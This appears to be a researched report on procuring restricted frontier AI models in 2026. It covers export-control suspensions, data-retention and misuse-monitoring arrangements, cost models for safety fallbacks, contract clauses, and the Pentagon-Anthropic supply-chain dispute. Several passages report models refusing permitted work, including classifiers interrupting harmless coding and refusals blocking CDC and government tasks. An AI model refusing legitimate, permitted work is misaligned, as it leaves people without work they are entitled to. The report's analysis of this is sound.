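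Safety cases would be even more useful if OpenAI also reopened them when it changed the conditions on a model already on sale. For example, it plans to extend reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra to Daybreak Blue. The weights could stay the same, but verified individuals would gain abilities that only approved organisations have now. A safety case that relied on keeping those abilities within Daybreak Red would no longer be valid.

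## What should a company check before it buys, given that the conditions can change?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. By the end of that evening, no customer of any nationality could use either model. A company buying a restricted model therefore has to consider how the conditions might change, as well as what they are when it signs.

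### The June suspension

The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei that Anthropic would need a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, and would face penalties if it didn't comply. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. A bank in Ohio with an all-American staff and a bank in Frankfurt both lost access to Fable, though they could still use Opus 4.8.

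Customers had no warning, and Anthropic had very little. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* repeats a source's claim to Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. An administration official told Axios that the government had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

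If Anthropic is right that much weaker models could match what the Amazon researchers got from Fable, a buyer could not have predicted the order by studying what Fable could do. The way Anthropic talked about the model was a better clue. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

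Mythos 5 returned to selected American organisations on 26 June, and Fable returned to everyone on 1 July, although customers of the big cloud companies had to wait longer. Fable came back with a new classifier that interrupted harmless coding more often. The subscription terms had also changed. Anthropic had first planned to include Fable in subscriptions for two weeks, but instead included it until 7 July, for up to half of the weekly usage limit, and charged separately after that.

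The government also intervened at OpenAI, asking it to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A limit before general release disrupts customers less than a suspension, because they have not yet built anything on the model. But a company that had cancelled its contract with another supplier in expectation of GPT-5.6 would still have had a problem.

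### Who can change the conditions

The seller can change most usage conditions at any time. Since June, Anthropic has narrowed its biology classifier, cut prices and opened Mythos to individuals. These changes helped customers. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue fared worse, because their approval does not reduce refusals on the newest models.

The US government can act through formal orders or informal requests. Its 2 June executive order on testing advanced models is voluntary and explicitly avoids a licensing system, according to Axios. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement anyway. Anthropic has since promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Officials will therefore have more opportunity to object before a model goes on sale, which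 probably makes sudden withdrawals less likely and delayed launches more likely.

Cloud companies can change their terms for reselling a model. A company can also end up using Fable without buying it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warns that any software supplier can switch its product to such a model overnight. If the supplier of the online shop's accounting software does this, the shop's financial records may go to a model it has never assessed, under conditions it has never read.

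### What happened to the promise that nothing would be stored

Some business customers had an arrangement called zero data retention, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. Banks and law firms wanted it because they handle clients' confidential information. The arrangement always allowed Anthropic to keep data to comply with the law or combat misuse, and Anthropic also kept the results of its safety classifiers.

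Customers that wanted Fable 5 had to accept 30 days of data storage, which Forrester described as overriding agreements that companies had already negotiated. The rule did not affect older models, so a law firm could keep its existing agreement by staying with Opus. It also changed nothing for individual subscribers, whose data Anthropic already stored.

The retention rule is meant to catch attacks spread over many requests, which a system would miss if it deleted each request immediately. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read the stored conversations, and that only a small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged ones, with every access recorded in a log the reviewers can't alter.

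These protections reduce the risk of snooping, but they don't solve a bank's legal and contractual problem. A bank that lets a new company store customer data may have to notify its clients and amend its contracts with them. The law may also restrict who can read certain documents, which could rule out even a very trustworthy reviewer at Anthropic.

Forrester also worried that the 30-day retention period matched the 30 days in the White House's framework for sharing new models with the government, which brought safety monitoring close to government visibility. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the framework covers models, not customers' conversations. But Anthropic does keep data longer when the law requires it, so a foreign company has reason to ask about government access.

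### Storage under the customer's control

Competitors put commercial pressure on Anthropic to change its data retention rule. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI committed to zero retention for its frontier models and previewed a way to look for misuse across several interactions while keeping zero retention. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Aaron Levie, chief executive of Box, predicted Anthropic would change its policy because "they'll see it in the revenue".

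Less than three months after introducing its data retention requirement, Anthropic announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported. Under EFS, the customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems search them for patterns of misuse and send any alerts to the customer's security staff, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations.

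Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* credits more than 100 companies, including the largest US banks, with helping to design the system. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

EFS suits a bank that wants to catch someone using a stolen password or an AI agent exceeding its instructions. It is weaker when the people who receive the alerts are themselves misusing the model, although the ordinary classifiers still block requests and Anthropic can still enforce its policy. This weakness may be one reason Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations.

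The default for Fable 5.2 is still 30 days of data retention, but the alternative has changed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that EFS entered public beta in late November, meaning that Anthropic offers it before it is finished. Meanwhile, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with the older form of zero retention for their own internal applications. This exception is temporary, and Anthropic may change or withdraw it. A bank could rely on it for a pilot project but would be unwise to build a five-year system on it.

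A buyer still needs to check what "zero retention" means. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a flagged session for up to two years, even for customers with zero retention. That is hard to reconcile with the description of EFS, which says the data stays with the customer, so the buyer should ask in writing what happens to a flagged session under EFS.

Some features are also not covered by the arrangement. If a developer uploads a document through Anthropic's file storage service, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires, and the system may not warn the developer. Under EFS, Anthropic refuses batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together to be answered later at a discount. Anthropic says EFS does not change its prices, but a company that relies on the batch discount will pay more.

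### The same model from different clouds

The company that holds the data depends on where the customer buys the model.

| Where the company buys Fable 5.2 | Who handles stored data by default | EFS in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, directly or on AWS | Anthropic | Beta |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Beta, run by Amazon |
| Google Cloud, version managed by Google | Google | Beta, run by Google |
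| Google Cloud, version managed by Anthropic | Anthropic | Beta |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Not yet available |

Amazon and Google each offer Claude in two ways that a purchasing department could easily confuse. A bank that has approved Amazon but not Anthropic to hold its data needs Amazon's Bedrock, because Anthropic handles the data on "Claude Platform on AWS", despite the name. Anthropic's agreement for protecting patient records does not cover Bedrock or the version that Google manages, so an American hospital using either would have to rely on the cloud company's own agreement.

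Buyers can also get conflicting answers about where their data will go. Amazon's launch notice for Fable 5, quoted on Hacker News, warned customers that their data would leave Amazon's security boundary, but Anthropic's help page told Bedrock customers that their data would stay inside it. Amazon now calls its setting for sharing data with the model's developer "legacy", and describes another in which Amazon staff do any human review (AWS's *Data retention*). A buyer should get the current answer from whichever company will hold the data, and keep a dated copy.

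### Is the stronger model worth its price?

Suppose the stronger model completes 90% of a company's tasks, and the weaker model, which takes over after a block, completes 75%. An ordinary software team falls back to the weaker model on 2% of its tasks, so its success rate is 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 75, or 89.7%. A security team falls back on 60% of its tasks, so its success rate is 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 75, or 81%.

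Each team could instead buy the weaker model directly and complete 75% of its tasks. The stronger model adds 14.7 percentage points for the software team and 6 for the security team. Suppose a task costs $2 on the stronger model and $1 on the weaker one. As *Behold Mythos!* noted, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 in June.

Whether the security team gets worse value depends on when the blocks occur. If a block comes immediately and costs nothing, the team pays $1 for each blocked task, the same as with the weaker model, and pays the higher price only for tasks that aren't blocked. If b is the share of tasks blocked, the extra cost per task is (1 − b) × $1 and the success rate rises by (1 − b) × 15 points. The (1 − b) cancels, so both teams pay $6.67 for each additional completed task.

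If a block comes halfway through a task, the customer pays $1 for the stronger model's unfinished work and another $1 for the weaker model to do the task.

| | Software team | Security team |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a fallback | 2% | 60% |
| Success rate | 89.7% | 81% |
| Gain over the weaker model alone | 14.7 points | 6 points |
| Cost per extra success, immediate blocks | $6.67 | $6.67 |
| Cost per extra success, halfway blocks | $6.80 | $16.67 |

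If a completed task saves $10 of staff time, the software team should buy the stronger model whether the blocks come early or late. The security team should buy it only if they come early. On long tasks the blocks often come late, as Anthropic's exploit-writing test showed. A monthly fee would also be worse value for the security team, which would pay the same amount for fewer extra successes.

The security team has two better options. The first is to send the tasks that will probably be blocked straight to the weaker model and use the stronger one for the rest. That keeps its success rate at 81% and brings its cost per extra success back to $6.67. The second is to apply for Mythos, which costs the same as Fable and would raise the success rate to 90% if the approval covers all the team's work. At 1,000 tasks a month, the team would complete 90 more tasks than it would by splitting the work.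 Those tasks would be worth $900 and add $600 in costs. A gain of $300 a month justifies some paperwork but probably not a new system of background checks and managed devices.

All this assumes that the blocked tasks are no harder than the others and that taking over partway through doesn't make the weaker model perform worse. Published benchmarks can't show whether either assumption holds for a particular company, so the company needs its own trial.

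### Running a trial

The trial should use real tasks with their usual files and connected tools, because the classifiers check those too. Staff should record how often and when fallbacks happened, which model finished the task, what the task cost and whether the result was usable.

A small trial is enough to find a serious fallback problem. If none of 100 varied tasks triggers a fallback, the true fallback rate is probably below 3%. Measuring the benefit takes a larger trial. At the usual levels of significance and power, the software team would need about 100 tasks on each model to detect its 14.7-point gain, and the security team would need about 740 on each to detect its 6-point gain. Running the same tasks on both models usually reduces these numbers. A company that can't run a trial that large should be sceptical of a six-point advantage found with twenty tasks.

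The trial result also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic says it will not retire Fable 5 before 9 June 2027 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*), but that promise covers only the model's availability, and Anthropic changed the model's safeguards several times in the first three months. The buyer should keep a few dozen of its trial tasks and rerun them whenever the seller announces a change or staff notice one.

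### Who will use the model, and what will replace it

The June order made the nationality of a company's staff a condition of access. Under export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written by the law firm during the suspension, advises companies to identify which employees, contractors and affiliates can access such a model, directly or through another system.

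Indirect access is easy to miss. Suppose an American company blocks its engineers in India from using Fable but leaves the model connected to the program that reviews all new code. When an engineer in India submits code, the program sends it to Fable, so the company may have broken the rule even though nobody in India opened the model. Employers should take legal advice before they sort staff by nationality, because discrimination law limits what they can do.

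Greenberg Traurig also recommends searching internal software for every connection to the model, including aliases and fallback settings that might still lead to it. A company that has a list of these connections can switch models in an afternoon and is less likely to discover a connection only when it fails.

A tested substitute makes a suspension much less disruptive. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. If the software team had switched immediately to a model that completed 75% of its tasks, its average success rate over the year would have fallen from 89.7% to 88.9%. Without a substitute, it would have completed no tasks for those 19 days, and the average would have fallen to about 85%. The yearly average doesn't reflect the full disruption, because a company can't leave customer complaints unanswered for that long.

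Opus 4.8 would have been an adequate substitute in June because the order did not affect it. A model from another developer also protects the company if it has a dispute with Anthropic, and a downloadable model protects it if any seller decides to end access. Greenberg Traurig notes that switching may raise questions about data handling, promises to customers and industry rules. The company should answer these before it needs the substitute, because it will not have time during a suspension.

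### What the standard terms give the buyer

Under Anthropic's standard business terms, the customer bears most of the loss from a suspension. ConductAtlas, a service that analyses companies' terms, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic suspend service if the law prohibits it or if one of Anthropic's suppliers cuts it off. Anthropic may also suspend service if providing it would become materially more expensive. Anthropic is not liable for the customer's losses, including lost profits, in any of these cases.

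The customer can end the contract at any time. Anthropic must give 30 days' notice to end it for its own convenience, but may end it immediately if it reasonably believes that the law forbids the service (ConductAtlas). Thirty days is short for a company that has built the model into its products. The right to leave is worth less to a customer that has paid a year in advance and can't get the money back.

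Tech Jacks Solutions repeated a Forbes report that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had upgraded their subscriptions between 9 and 14 June, but could not confirm the offer on Anthropic's website. Developers who pay by the token had less need of refunds because they stopped paying for Fable when it stopped working. Their work was still interrupted, and the standard terms provide no compensation for that.

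Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates its commercial terms, data processing agreement, usage policy, list of supported regions or service-specific terms. The promise does not cover changes to classifiers, fallback models or which models require 30-day retention. A new classifier could therefore interrupt a customer's programmers without any notice by email. The service-specific terms are worth reading carefully, because they override the general ones when the two conflict (Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*).

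Prices may change too. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to apply a new list price 30 days after posting it or when the customer received notice, whichever came first, so an email could have raised the price the same day. A buyer should check whether the current terms allow this, or agree on a fixed price.

### What financial rules require

Financial firms in the European Union must by law address many of these issues. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Their contracts with technology suppliers must specify where the supplier processes data, how either side can end the contract and with how much notice.

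The requirements are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function. The supplier must then agree to performance targets, inspections by the customer and notice of developments that could materially affect the service. The firm needs a tested exit plan, and the contract must provide an adequate transition period.

For example, a Frankfurt bank that uses Fable to tidy meeting notes could probably manage without it for three weeks. If the bank uses Fable to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, it almost certainly falls under the stricter rules. Anthropic's standard terms then look inadequate, because thirty days may be too short to move a fraud system and a suspension can begin immediately. The bank would need a negotiated contract. It would also need a second system that can take over the same day, because a government order can override any transition period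 Anthropic agrees to.

### Clauses to ask for

Forrester advises companies to make software suppliers disclose which models they use, how data moves between them and what safeguards apply. It also recommends asking important security suppliers for a 12- to 24-month plan for adopting models like Fable, including the effect on prices. The table lists further clauses that address changes customers have already experienced.

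| What might change | A reasonable clause |
|---|---|
| Classifiers or fallback model | Advance notice of planned changes, same-day notice of urgent ones, and a right to leave if fallbacks on an agreed set of tasks exceed a limit |
| Data storage | No new storage without the customer's consent, and time to move if the seller withdraws an exception |
| Access, because of a government order | Refund of prepaid fees for the lost period, and use of the next-best model at its normal price |
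| The whole service | At least 90 days' notice unless the law requires less |
| The model inside another supplier's product | Disclosure and approval before the supplier switches to a model with new conditions |

Anthropic and OpenAI could not reasonably promise advance notice of every classifier change, because announcing a jailbreak fix 30 days before it arrives would help attackers. Notice on the day of the change would not have this drawback.

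The fallback limit is probably the hardest clause to obtain, because the seller can't control what its customers ask. Agreeing on a set of test tasks solves most of this problem. The software team might set the limit at 10%. At that limit, it would succeed on 88.5% of tasks, and with halfway blocks each extra success would cost about $7.40, less than the $10 it saves. If fallbacks reached 40%, each extra success would cost about $11.11, and the team would be better off with the weaker model.

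Large customers can negotiate. The banks that objected to 30-day storage got a new system within months. The online shop lacks that influence and will have to accept the standard terms, so it should avoid paying far in advance, keep a second model ready and keep its most sensitive records out of any system whose storage rules might change. It should also ask its accounting software company which model the software uses.

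## Whose usage rules apply when a government is the buyer?

The online shop has to accept Anthropic's standard terms, but a government can often insist on its own. The US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal weapons that act without human control. The department responded by excluding the company from its supply chain.

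A government has lawful uses for AI that no private customer has. An army may kill people and an intelligence agency may intercept messages, but sellers write most usage policies for customers who may do neither. A private buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can only negotiate or leave, while a government can also regulate the seller, as happened to Anthropic again in June when an export order took Fable off the market.

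### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department also had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Claude Gov's terms were looser than the public ones, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

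For a long time the department did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department wanted a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

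Anthropic had different reasons for each limit. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, Dario Amodei argued that AI makes things possible that existing law does not address. For example, an analyst who reads 50 files a day, 250 days a year, would need 20,000 years to read one file on each of 250 million adults. The cost of labour has therefore protected privacy even where the law does not, and a model that reads files cheaply removes that protection. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

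NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice, but it objected to a supplier having any say. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in December Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called for permission when the need arose. A commander with minutes to decide could hardly rely on getting permission that way.

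Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael still took the episode as a sign that the company might disable its software.

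At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a risk with calling it essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

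### The ban

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. A literal reading of that rule would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

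The formal designation came on 3 March and was narrower. It barred Anthropic from supplying certain department systems, directly or through contractors. In his memo justifying it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. The company estimated the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. By April, White House officials were discussing with Amodei how the government might work with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

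### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, and challenges under the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
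| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down the designation, 27 August 2026 | Upheld the designation, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also held that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. Undisputed evidence contradicted Michael's main fear by showing that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it has been delivered to the department's systems, and that the department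 tests each new model before use. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

Lin did not order the department to buy Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that a customer may reject a seller's terms, but the government may not use unrelated powers to punish the seller for offering them.

In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war. In September it ruled for the government by two votes to one. Its opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies heavily on the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped government users'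 tasks more than once.

The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes its explanation that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but reasoned that each new version brings new training and that the department can't use the old one forever.

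The two courts disagree less about the law than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, whose definition is narrower. They disagree more sharply about motive. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. This is partly because Lin was also reviewing the President's and Hegseth's announcements, which attacked Anthropic's ideology.

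Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" requires deception because it takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage". In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

The dissent is more persuasive on this point. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and many add classifiers. If openly disclosed restrictions count as manipulation, nearly every model described so far could qualify as a supply chain risk. The department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But the majority let the department choose a "clean break" over a detailed review of how each contractor used Claude, so having to make those findings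 may not restrain it much.

### The position in December 2026

The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the department and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's work. Lin's order blocks the wider measures, so civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may use it in work unrelated to the department. MeriTalk described much the same position after the first rulings in April.

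Some contractors may stop using Claude even for commercial work. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. A company with separate teams on Pentagon and commercial projects may find it easier to ban Claude everywhere than to prove that the Pentagon team never used it.

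On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose a rehearing.

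### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two written limits at the centre of the dispute. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company might never have found out.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the CDC's work. A letter waiving the usage policy would not have been enough, because the refusals came from the product itself.

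| | The model performs the task | The model refuses the task |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows the use | The agency gets what it wants | The agency has permission but no result |
| The contract forbids the use | The agency can breach the contract, perhaps unnoticed | The contract and the software both stand in the way |

An "all lawful uses" clause moves an agency from the bottom row to the top one, but the agency needs a different configuration or a differently trained model to move from the right column to the left. For example, the biology classifiers would still apply to a health agency that buys Fable under such a clause.

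The government told Judge Lin that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a future model to reflect the company's "moral and policy judgments". Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped punishment by signing. The government's argument also implies that the clause could not have given the department the certainty it said it needed that the model would perform.

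A buyer that needs reliable performance should ask for a configuration without the relevant safeguards and keep the old version until a new one passes its tests. As the majority pointed out, though, it can't keep the old version forever.

### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the agreement's safety layer "safety theater".

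That may be too harsh. OpenAI accepted looser terms than the strict ones Anthropic had for Claude Gov, but it kept software that could block requests, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. If those safeguards work as OpenAI described, it could have more practical control over the military's use than Anthropic had. The extent of that control depends on whether OpenAI would let the safeguards block a use that the department considers lawful.

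Google reportedly agreed in April to allow its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", with a statement that the AI is not meant for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That statement is weaker than a prohibition, because a customer could use the AI for those purposes without clearly breaching the contract.

### Rules for civilian purchases

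In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how US agencies spend money, issued memorandum M-26-04 on language models. The memorandum mainly carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. It also tells agencies to obtain the seller's acceptable use policy, documentation such as model or system cards, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs.

Agencies need a model's documentation as well as its usage policy. A health agency, for example, would learn almost nothing from Anthropic's usage policy about which legitimate biology questions Fable blocks. Agencies should also ask for updates, since a system card describes the safeguards only as they were at launch.

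M-26-04 asks agencies to find out the seller's rules, whereas the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the government's shared purchasing contracts, proposed to override them. Its draft clause of March 2026 would license the government to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also bar the system from refusing work because of the seller's discretionary policies. This second requirement goes much further because it applies to limits built into the model. A seller could meet the first by changing its written terms, but might need a separate configuration to meet the second. GSA invited comments on the draft, so sellers should check the wording of the contract they are offered.

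The European Union's voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, updated in 2025, start with the buyer, who describes the system's intended purpose in an annex. The supplier must then provide a system suited to that purpose, with technical documentation and instructions. For example, a health agency could specify that it needs a model to analyse laboratory reports on dangerous pathogens. If a classifier blocked those reports, the supplier would have failed to deliver what the contract required, and the two sides would not have to argue about every other lawful use.

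This works well when the agency knows what it wants. It suits a general assistant less well, because staff find new uses every week and the annex would soon be out of date. It also isn't a ready solution for the Pentagon, because the clauses follow the EU's AI Act, which excludes military systems.

### Who should decide what a lawful use is?

The government argues that its officials should set the usage rules because they are accountable to voters, legislatures and courts, and a software company is not. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the court's majority as leaving the balance of risks to "the President and the Secretary of War". The argument is also practical, because if every supplier set its own limits, what a soldier could do with a system would depend on whose model the contractor used.

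Suppliers reply that they know how their models fail and that no company has to sell a product for a use it considers dangerous. They can add that "lawful" is a looser limit than it sounds. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, and secrecy can keep a surveillance programme away from the courts for years.

Anthropic's reliability argument is much stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Testers can study whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, and a contract could lift the restriction once the model passed agreed tests. But a model that surveilled Americans perfectly would worry Anthropic more than an unreliable one, so its objection to surveillance is political and moral. A company may still refuse to sell on such grounds, but it has no special expertise in them. A law passed by Congress would be a better safeguard than one supplier's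 terms, because Anthropic could drop its limit tomorrow or the department could buy from someone else.

The department could have settled most of this dispute with its ordinary purchasing powers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The department argued in court that ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of systems that contractors build for it. This is a real difficulty, but Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules appear to address risks from subcontractors. A contract clause could also bar Claude from particular systems.

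Designation, unlike these narrower measures, gives other suppliers a reason to stay quiet about what their models do badly. As Henderson warned, the next supplier will know that it must accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national security threat. The military needs to know a model's weaknesses before relying on it in combat.

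## Are usage restrictions material terms of the product, and should they be?

The Pentagon fell out with a supplier over two usage restrictions, so those terms mattered to that buyer. Most customers can't negotiate and depend on general law to make sellers tell them what they are buying. American deception law, contract law and European consumer law each have their own test for which facts are material.

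The tests are worded differently, but under all of them a fact is material if it would affect a reasonable buyer's decision, so a restriction that regularly sends a customer's work to a weaker model is material to that customer. A company may still sell a product with serious drawbacks if it discloses them properly, so the legal result depends mostly on what the seller said and when. The table gives the likely result for a disclosed fallback, a hidden limit like the one Fable 5 had at launch, and a restriction that the seller tightens after the customer has paid. These results are predictions, because courts appear not to have applied the rules to a safety fallback yet.

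| Field of law | Disclosed fallback | Hidden limit | Restriction tightened after purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deception law | Lawful unless the advertising contradicts it | Probably deceptive towards the customers it affects | Lawful unless the seller promised stability or the change is unfair |
| US contract law | Part of the bargain | Possible misrepresentation | Depends on the written terms and on good faith |
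| EU consumer law | Lawful if the notice is clear | Probably a misleading omission | Notice and a right to leave if the harm is more than minor |
| EU AI Act | Companies that build on the model should be told | Conflicts with the duty to explain limitations | The developer must update its documentation |

### What counts as material in US deception law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main federal law against deceptive business practices. The FTC's policy statement (1983) defines a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choice of a product or how they use it.

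The FTC presumes that some facts are material, including anything the seller expressly claims and central characteristics such as a product's purpose, safety, effectiveness and cost. If no presumption applies, the agency can use other evidence, such as a survey or the fact that a product with the feature costs more than one without it. In June, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. Customers paid the difference to get Fable's answers, which they don't receive when a fallback occurs.

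How much a fallback matters depends on how often it happens. The security team in the earlier example pays $6.67 for each extra success when blocks cost nothing, and each success saves it $10 of staff time. If blocks come halfway through a task, the cost rises to $6.67 ÷ (1 − b), where b is the share of tasks blocked. That cost passes $10 when b passes one third. If the team expects a fallback on 10% of its tasks and the true figure is 40%, the error changes its decision. The same restriction is trivial for a law firm that gets a fallback on 1% of its tasks.

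When a practice mainly affects a particular group, the FTC judges it from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. A restriction on biology can therefore be material even though most customers never notice it.

Anthropic's disclosed fallback probably passes the test, because a biologist who has read the warning on the company's help page can hardly claim to be surprised by the fallback.

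Advertising could still be misleading. The FTC warns that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If a seller advertised Fable to drug companies with a biology score that only Mythos had achieved, a footnote about safeguards might not correct the false impression. A true average can also mislead. Anthropic's statement that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback was fair to the general public but would be misleading in an advertisement aimed at virologists.

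Sellers don't have to volunteer everything that would help a buyer. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if leaving the fact out makes a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation misleading. Anthropic tells security workers on its help page to expect high fallback rates but gives no measured figure. That omission alone probably breaks no rule.

The hidden limit is harder to defend. The FTC presumes an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary customer would need the omitted information to evaluate the product. Anthropic knew that customers building language models would get weaker answers and designed the limit so that those customers would not notice.

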